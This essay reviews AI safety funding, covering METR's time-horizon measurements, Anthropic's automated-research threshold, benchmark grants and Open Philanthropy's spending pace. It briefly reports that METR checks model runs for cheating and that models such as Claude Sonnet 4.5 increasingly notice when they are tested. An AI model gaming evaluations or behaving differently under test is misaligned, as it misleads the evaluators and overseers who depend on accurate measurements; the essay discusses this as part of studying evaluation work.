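These groups have different rules about company money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of those that build the most advanced models, though Barnes had earlier been willing to take some staff donations. METR's researchers judge companies' arguments that their models are safe, and a company paying for that judgment could choose a more lenient evaluator next time. Some conflict remains because companies give METR free use of their models and could withdraw it. The rule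 also makes hiring harder, since METR has to compete with the companies' salaries. Epoch does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do and to keep full editorial control of what it publishes. Taking company money is less of a problem for Epoch because it mostly measures trends and doesn't certify products as safe, but companies do use its benchmark scores to advertise their models.

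### What a measurement was supposed to achieve

Open Philanthropy argued in 2023 that existing benchmarks couldn't show how dangerous AI was about to become. Most asked a chatbot self-contained questions, and people who disagreed about AI drew different conclusions from the same scores. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks so consequential that a high score would worry sceptics and a low score would reassure pessimists. One example it liked was DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI to make a million dollars.

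Once people agreed on what AI can do, a company could promise to add safeguards when its models reached a certain level of capability, and lawmakers could tie rules to the same level. If powerful AI was close, good measurements might also convince people who doubted it.

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the request, expected this work to make superhuman AI arrive sooner. Benchmarks might attract investment by showing what AI could be used for, and they would help researchers see which changes to a model worked. Cotra thought the benefits outweighed this harm but worried about the "unilateralist's curse", which is that when any one of many funders can start a harmful project alone, the funder who most overrates it will probably do so. Cotra therefore asked for the views of 47 people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four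 had no idea and one leaned against. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, a narrow majority would still have been in favour.

The survey was a better safeguard than anything Open Philanthropy described for the OpenAI grant, which raised the same worry about speeding up AI. But not all the respondents were independent. They included at least two Open Philanthropy staff and Christiano, who is married to Cotra and whose centre still housed the evaluations team. Cotra had ruled out an application from that team for this reason. Respondents were also told to ignore other uses of the money, so their answers could show whether the funding would do more harm than good, but not whether the money would do more good elsewhere. One respondent who was firmly in favour still thought it about 50 per cent likely that Cotra had something better to do.

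Nate Soares of MIRI was one of the four with no idea. He thought evaluations might well give people a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for responding once a test showed a dangerous ability. His objection is hard to answer with better tests, because a measurement reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The best-known result of this work is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

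METR began with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear test of success. It pays professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people need two, four and eight hours, this is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. The ordinary average would be four hours and 40 minutes, because one slow person affects it more. METR then has the model attempt each task six times and checks for cheating. Finally it fits a curve to the results:

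p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is. To find the task length for any other success rate, METR (2026) rearranges the equation to give t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

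Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. At a success rate of 80 per cent, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the model can do one-hour tasks. If β is a half, the quarter is squared, and the model can reach the same success rate only on 15-minute tasks.

| Time a person needs | Chance of success if β = 1 | Chance of success if β = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
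| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

Both models have a horizon of four hours, but an employer who needs reliable work on short tasks would much prefer the first.

The horizon measures difficulty, although people often take it to be the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

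*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. After enlarging its task set, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, cites four hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If that horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach about 33 hours after a year, which METR couldn't have measured with the tasks it had. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

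Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's answer to this problem that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and some that are harder to score. The rapid growth continued on tasks that a computer can check (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

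The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people really need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a four-hour horizon could really be anything from under two hours to over nine.

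A larger doubt is whether success on tidy tasks carries over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, so their 50 per cent horizon on that work was at most a few hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do. But OpenAI's figures also show fast progress. In March the agents completed only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so by October they did better on tasks twice as long.

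METR's chart hasn't produced the agreement that Open Philanthropy wanted from benchmarks, but it has changed what people argue about. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Open Philanthropy can take only limited credit for this change, because METR did the work and other donors paid for most of it.

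### Did anyone act on the results?

METR developed an early version of the idea that companies should strengthen their safeguards as their models reach measured levels of ability, and many companies have since adopted such policies. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

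In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it hadn't reached the threshold. It let METR examine this claim for about 11 weeks, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Its overall estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast, and it attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold when it reported that it hadn't.

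METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. The timing suggests that METR's assessment mattered, though it may only have brought the announcement forward. Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis, and one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

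Companies have also given outside assessors much better access. The evaluations team's early work for OpenAI and Anthropic had been informal. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

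Governments have begun to require outside checks too. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such a law is useful only if competent auditors exist, and philanthropists paid people to learn this work years before any law created demand for it. That is probably the strongest argument that they were right to start early.

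But none of this shows that AI has become safer. The pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled during the year that METR examined. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, before METR had published its findings. Anthropic has now met its own threshold, and its response will make it clearer whether Soares was right to doubt that anyone had a plan.

### A test can double as a training course

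An agent benchmark consists of a job, a simulated workplace and an automatic way to score the result. Developers need the same things to train an agent by trial and error, so a good test of whether AI can do a job is close to a training environment for that job.

One critic complained that at least two of Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants had gone to professors who build agents. Princeton, for instance, received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal is to build intelligent agents. Open Philanthropy had excluded proposals to design better agents, but it couldn't stop grantees from using what they learned. It would also have been hard to find people who could write a demanding test for agents but had no interest in improving them. Some groups limit the problem by keeping their tasks secret, as METR does with part of its set. AI companies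 also make their own training tasks, so $25 million of academic benchmarks probably didn't speed them up much.

In April 2025, Epoch's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train and test their agents. People in the AI safety movement were angry because donors who feared rapid AI progress had paid for the research that gave the founders their expertise and reputation. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $13.3 million by the end of March, and Epoch lists another $8.5 million from it in April.

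The founders didn't share those fears and expected automation to make people vastly richer. Epoch says that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI is good for the world, that the organisation is neutral, and that many of its projects may help AI progress. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, and Open Philanthropy later gave $70,000 to improve the benchmark. A funder that wants impartial data has reason to support people who disagree about AI, but it has to expect some of them to act on views it dislikes.

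It is hard to say how much harm Mechanize has added, because its founders could have joined an AI company instead and other firms sell similar training tasks. The episode didn't stop Coefficient Giving from renewing its support for Epoch the following year, with $68 million. The announcement presented Epoch as a "public source of truth" on AI's progress and didn't mention Mechanize.

### The value of an outsider's approval

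An independent assessment of its product makes a company look responsible, even if the assessors saw only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it. McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would show competitors how to go faster. That may be true, but without it the public has to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

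METR also has reasons to be polite to the companies it assesses. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but regulators and customers would want a comparison of the companies' safety, and a company might hesitate to admit assessors who publish one.

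METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticize the companies it assesses. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August report understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These criticisms would have been much harder to make without access to unpublished data. Assessors are most likely to lend a company unearned respectability when they have little access and report only that they found nothing wrong.

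Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. METR's work at Anthropic partly avoids this problem because it draws on company records and interviews with researchers, which don't depend on how a model behaves during a test.

### Money and people that could have gone elsewhere

METR's largest grant probably didn't divert money from alignment research. It came from the Audacious Project, whose donors support many causes, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have paid for such research. For this grant, then, the remaining complaint is unconvincing: that tests reveal dangers without removing them, so the money should have gone to research that makes systems safer. One person who replied to Barnes's appeal for donations counted METR's ability to raise money from donors like these as a reason for effective altruists to give elsewhere.

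The complaint is fairer against Open Philanthropy, which could have spent its $25 million on interpretability or other technical work. But in 2023 very few benchmarks measured what an agent could do in a real job, and the companies' promises to add safeguards at certain levels of ability would have meant little without a way to tell when their models had reached those levels. Evaluations also did not crowd out other research later. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Epoch comes to about $23 million a year, while its latest commitment to Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be misaligned, is more than $35 million a year.

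As with interpretability, the researchers' time probably mattered more than the money spent. METR recruits researchers who might otherwise work at AI companies, and some could have worked on alignment instead. Its staff now include Josh Engels, who helped show that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders, and Cotra, who had decided where the benchmark money went. Their time is well spent if companies act on what they find, but if companies only publish the findings and carry on, they would have done more good working on ways to make the models safe.

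## 2022 to 2026: did funders spend too little, too late?

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, about six times as much as in 2024. If that amount is sensible now, critics can reasonably ask why it gave so much less in earlier years, when hardly any other philanthropists were interested.

### The totals and what they count

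Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. The published totals for earlier years cover different things, so they are not directly comparable.

| Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2024 | $336 million | AI safety grants, as an outsider classified them |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical safety research |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
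| 2025 | $157 million | Technical safety research |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion | Technical safety, security and field-building |

The $336 million figure comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and is based on a search of the funder's public database for work on the risks of advanced AI. The overview puts spending in 2023 at about $46 million. That figure and the $168 million for 2024 use different definitions, so they don't show that spending almost quadrupled in a year. Technical research alone received only $46 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

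Commitments also exceed current spending, because large grants such as Redwood Research's cover more than one year. But funding grew by any definition. Technical safety giving more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, across more than 200 grants.

### What the funder says about its own pace

Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, wrote the annual reviews for these years, and his explanation for past spending changed from one to the next. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger (2023) said spending on long-term risks, including AI, had been limited mostly by the number and size of good opportunities. These causes had received about 30 per cent of the funder's money up to then.

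A year later Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, blamed slow hiring. Grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff who made them had only doubled. When interest in AI surged after ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy didn't have enough people to take up all the new opportunities.

The two explanations may describe the same problem. A funder with few investigators meets few applicants and helps start few organisations, so it can mistake its own shortage of staff for a shortage of good projects.

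Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) thought "that rate of spending was too slow". One cause was again hiring, since a search for a senior outsider with technical experience had failed. The other was disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice that the research was becoming more productive as AI systems improved, because researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real models.

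Disappointing results from early grants are a poor reason to hold back if the conditions that produced them have changed. The results of a 2018 grant for experiments on systems that could barely write a paragraph give little evidence of how the same experiments would go in 2024. A hits-based funder should also have expected most of its early grants to disappoint.

These admissions deserve some suspicion too. Giving too little is one of the easier mistakes for a funder to admit, because the admission implies that the choice of projects was sound. Fast progress in AI has also made early spending look wiser than it could have at the time. Berger admits to starting each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow.

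The funder hasn't been good at predicting its own pace either. In March 2026, Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff would spend time helping new organisations start. That giving is now on course to nearly triple.

### The case for having waited

In the early years Open Philanthropy often couldn't tell whether an intervention would help or do harm. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, quote a 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the funder's work on AI policy. Muehlhauser didn't know whether tighter rules in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks, or increase them by shifting development to countries with lower standards. More money would not have resolved that doubt, so Open Philanthropy paid mainly for academic research, new institutions and training.

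There were also few people to fund. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students had thought up. Its first cohort under its present name, MATS, had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and it is hard to see what it would have done with $10 million. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger's wife works there, as Berger's letter discloses.)

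This example supports the critics as much as the funder. It suggests that larger grants to existing groups would have achieved little in 2019, but that starting five such programmes instead of one might have achieved a lot. Researchers take years to train, so a funder that trains too few can't make up for it later. MATS now admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so a cohort of 100 attracts about 1,400 to 2,500 applications. Many of the applicants may be unsuitable, but people who want to enter the field are no longer scarce.

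The remaining argument for restraint is that unspent money can do good later, and Open Philanthropy's main donors had plenty of it. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion in Good Ventures. Given those figures, the grants to MIRI and OpenAI are unlikely to have used up money that other alignment research needed. So complaints that research was neglected before 2022 are mostly complaints that funders spent too little.

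The donors' available assets fell by about half during 2022, and Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023. AI safety also competes for money with causes outside AI. After the fall in assets, Open Philanthropy wanted its health grants to buy roughly an extra year of healthy life for every $50. At that rate, $100 million buys two million years of healthy life. Anyone who thinks AI safety should have had an extra $100 million in 2022 must believe that it would have done more good than that, or that the donors would otherwise have left the money idle.

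Coefficient Giving has argued that AI safety is underfunded, noting that climate change attracts about 20 times as much philanthropy. The comparison shows that AI safety receives relatively little funding, but not how much an additional dollar would achieve in either field.

The criticism that funders acted too late is most convincing for 2023 and 2024. By then ChatGPT had made the subject respectable, researchers had capable models to experiment on, and the donors' assets were recovering. But Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to make the grants, and it could have started looking for them years earlier.

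### A budget and two lines of work

A simple model shows why the size of a budget can matter more than how a funder divides it. Suppose a funder supports two lines of research, spending x million dollars on the first and y million on the second, and the value of the results is

V = ln(x) + 4 ln(y)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the money adds the same amount of value. The second line is four times as important. The split is best when an extra dollar would add the same value in either line. That value is proportional to 1/x in the first line and 4/y in the second, and these are equal when y is four times x.

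| Budget and split | First line | Second line | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, best split | $2 million | $8 million | 9.01 | none |
| $10 million, even split | $5 million | $5 million | 8.05 | 0.96 |
| $5 million, best split | $1 million | $4 million | 5.55 | 3.47 |
| $10 million, proportions reversed | $8 million | $2 million | 4.85 | 4.16 |

A funder that has no idea which line matters more and splits the money evenly loses 0.96. A funder that knows exactly which line matters more but spends only half the budget loses 3.47, over three times as much. The first funder could make up its loss with about a fifth more money, since an even split of $12.1 million is worth as much as the best split of $10 million.

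But the last row shows that ranking still matters, because a funder who gets the proportions backwards does worse than one who halves the budget. In the model, budget size matters more than ranking only while the error in ranking is moderate.

It also depends on three assumptions. One is that returns diminish logarithmically. Berger wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy assumes the same by default where it lacks data. Logarithmic returns make the first dollars the most valuable, but a new laboratory may achieve nothing until it can pay a whole team.

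Another assumption is that no grant does harm. If the second line is harmful, its term is subtracted from the total. Splitting $10 million into $2 million and $8 million then gives −7.62, while splitting $5 million into $1 million and $4 million gives −5.55, so halving the budget improves the result. The model therefore can't settle the argument over OpenAI, because the critics allege that funding it did harm.

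In the model, unspent money also has no value. Suppose instead that the funder has $10 million for each of two years, can save money from the first year for the second, and the same formula applies in both. Spending $10 million each year gives a total of 18.02, while spending $5 million in the first year and $15 million in the second gives 16.58. Saving the unspent $5 million therefore reduces the loss from 3.47 to 1.44, which is still more than the loss from an even split. Waiting is better only if a given result is worth more than about 1.7 times as much in the second year as in the first.

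That condition isn't absurd. Karnofsky argued in 2017 that safety research would get much easier as powerful AI came closer, and if he was right, a funder who waited could have achieved more than one who spent early. But in the model, research groups can triple their spending from one year to the next without any loss, while real groups have to find staff and offices first. Coefficient Giving now gives this as a reason to fund sooner, arguing that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years.

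### The FTX Future Fund

One funder, the Future Fund, did try to give quickly. It was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away $100 million to $1 billion by the end of the year, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's painstaking review of MIRI, was in charge.

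The Future Fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to award as they saw fit. Its staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. They approved one grant in less than 24 hours so that a law student could turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million after four months, including $20 million for AI.

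In November FTX collapsed and its customers' money turned out to be missing. The fund's staff resigned, writing in a letter quoted by Fortune (2022) that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Many grantees also had to return grants made after 11 August as part of the bankruptcy process.

None of this shows that the fund chose bad projects. In June, its staff thought regrantors had proposed fewer harmful grants than expected, but said it was too early to judge how much money the regrantors had wasted. They planned a proper review after the trial ended in the autumn, but the collapse came before anyone could see most of the results. The source of the money failed, and reviewing a student's research proposal more carefully would not have exposed a fraud at the exchange. Speed made the failure more damaging because people had left jobs and hired staff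 within weeks of hearing about money that never came.

The fund also distorted the decisions of others. Open Philanthropy lowered its standards because it predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks. One result was a grant towards buying Wytham Abbey, a mansion near Oxford, for conferences. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy raised its standards again and asked the owners to sell. Berger regretted the harm to the reputations of people who had nothing to do with the purchase, but he didn't think a few such grants were a serious fault in themselves, since a funder whose grants all still look good after expected funding halves was probably too cautious before.

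Coefficient Giving is hurrying now partly because of a similar forecast. It expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives the same reason for speeding up its health grants. The reasoning is sound if returns diminish, because the funder's own dollars will do more good now than in 2028, when dollars will be less scarce.

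Much of the expected money is tied to AI companies. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) predicts large gifts from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimates that $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and plans to invest at least $1 billion in 2026 for purposes that include AI model safety, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

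A fall in AI shares would shrink all of these fortunes at once, though nobody suggests that they are fraudulent. Organisations that had tripled in size to prepare for the new donors could then turn only to Coefficient Giving. However good their intentions, the new donors will also be in the awkward position of funding scrutiny of the companies that made them rich.

### A hundred hours or 12 days

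Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's $500,000 grant, or one hour for every $5,000. At that rate, $1 billion would take 200,000 hours, about a year's work for 100 people. Tsimerman's $10 million took 12 days. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

The slow process can make grants too small, because every reviewer has a chance to raise doubts, and doubts tend to shrink the grant, as they did for MIRI. It also takes up investigators' time, so other applicants wait or are never considered. The delay over lead poisoning arose in much the same way, and Berger wrote that each decision behind it had seemed reasonable on its own.

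The fast process is more likely to produce sign and ranking errors. An investigator with 12 days has to rely on reputation and on the opinions of people who are easy to reach, often friends. A Fields Medal is excellent evidence that someone can do mathematics but little evidence that they can run an institute. A quick decision also leaves critics less to examine later. The MIRI review produced written objections that people still argue about, whereas a 12-day investigation may leave little more than a short memo. Tsimerman's $10 million was an initial grant, though, so the funder can decline to give more if the institute disappoints.

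Whether a longer investigation is worthwhile depends on the waste it prevents and the good it delays. Suppose a funder is considering ten grants of $10 million each, of which eight would each do $10 million worth of good and two would achieve nothing. A six-month inquiry would expose one of the two failures and free $10 million for a project as good as the other eight, but it would also delay those eight. The inquiry would be just worthwhile if the delay reduced each good project's value by 10 per cent, a total loss of $8 million, but not if it reduced it by 15 per cent, a total loss of $12 million.

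Suppose instead that the inquiry exposes a failure that would have done $10 million worth of harm. Stopping the grant then gains $20 million, and the inquiry is worth its cost in both cases. So a funder should investigate slowly when a grant could plausibly backfire, as with money for a company that builds powerful AI, and can move quickly when funding a group of mathematicians whose most likely failure is to prove nothing useful. Short timelines strengthen the case for speed because delay does more harm, but they also leave less time to correct a harmful mistake.

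### How good is grantmakers' judgement?

All this would matter less if grantmakers could reliably predict which grants would succeed, and Open Philanthropy has published one of the few tests of whether they can. By March 2022 its investigators had made 2,850 predictions in their grant write-ups. A typical one gave a 70 per cent chance that a grantee would have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 743 that had come due and been marked true or false.

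Prieto used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, which is only somewhat better than that and close to the 0.21 that untrained volunteers scored on different questions in their first year of a forecasting tournament.

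Their confidence was mostly about right. Things they called 60 per cent likely happened roughly 60 per cent of the time. Events they called more than 90 per cent likely happened only a little over half the time, but that finding rests on just eight predictions. They were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.25 on a measure of this ability.

These numbers have several limitations. Investigators usually scored their own predictions, and many that were due had not yet been scored. They made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, so the study doesn't show what a long investigation could achieve. It also covers every cause the funder supported, not just AI. Most importantly, a grantee can meet every milestone without making AI any safer. GiveWell later did a similar study of 198 of its own forecasts and also found its score reasonable, with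 much room for improvement.

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, reviewed 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Some of them had attracted scathing criticism when the fund announced them. At least two years later, Sempere searched online for what each grantee had done and compared it with what the fund had hoped for.

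| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere could judge 17 of the 23 grants, and 11 of those did at least as well as expected. One of the successful grants gave $39,000 to a maker of videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. But Sempere couldn't say whether the viewers had become researchers or donors.

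Sempere made all the judgements alone, using a deliberately quick method, and left out five further grants because of possible conflicts of interest. A missing result didn't always mean a failed project, since some grantees turned out to have done unpublished or hard-to-find work. The grants were also tiny by current standards. All 23 together cost about $800,000, or 0.5 per cent of what Resolution may receive.

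Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to succeed much more often than the rest. A funder in a hurry could use this pattern, since checking someone's record takes an afternoon. But funding only people with such a record would have excluded the students who started MATS, and this approach helps least with the organisations that Coefficient Giving now wants to create from scratch.
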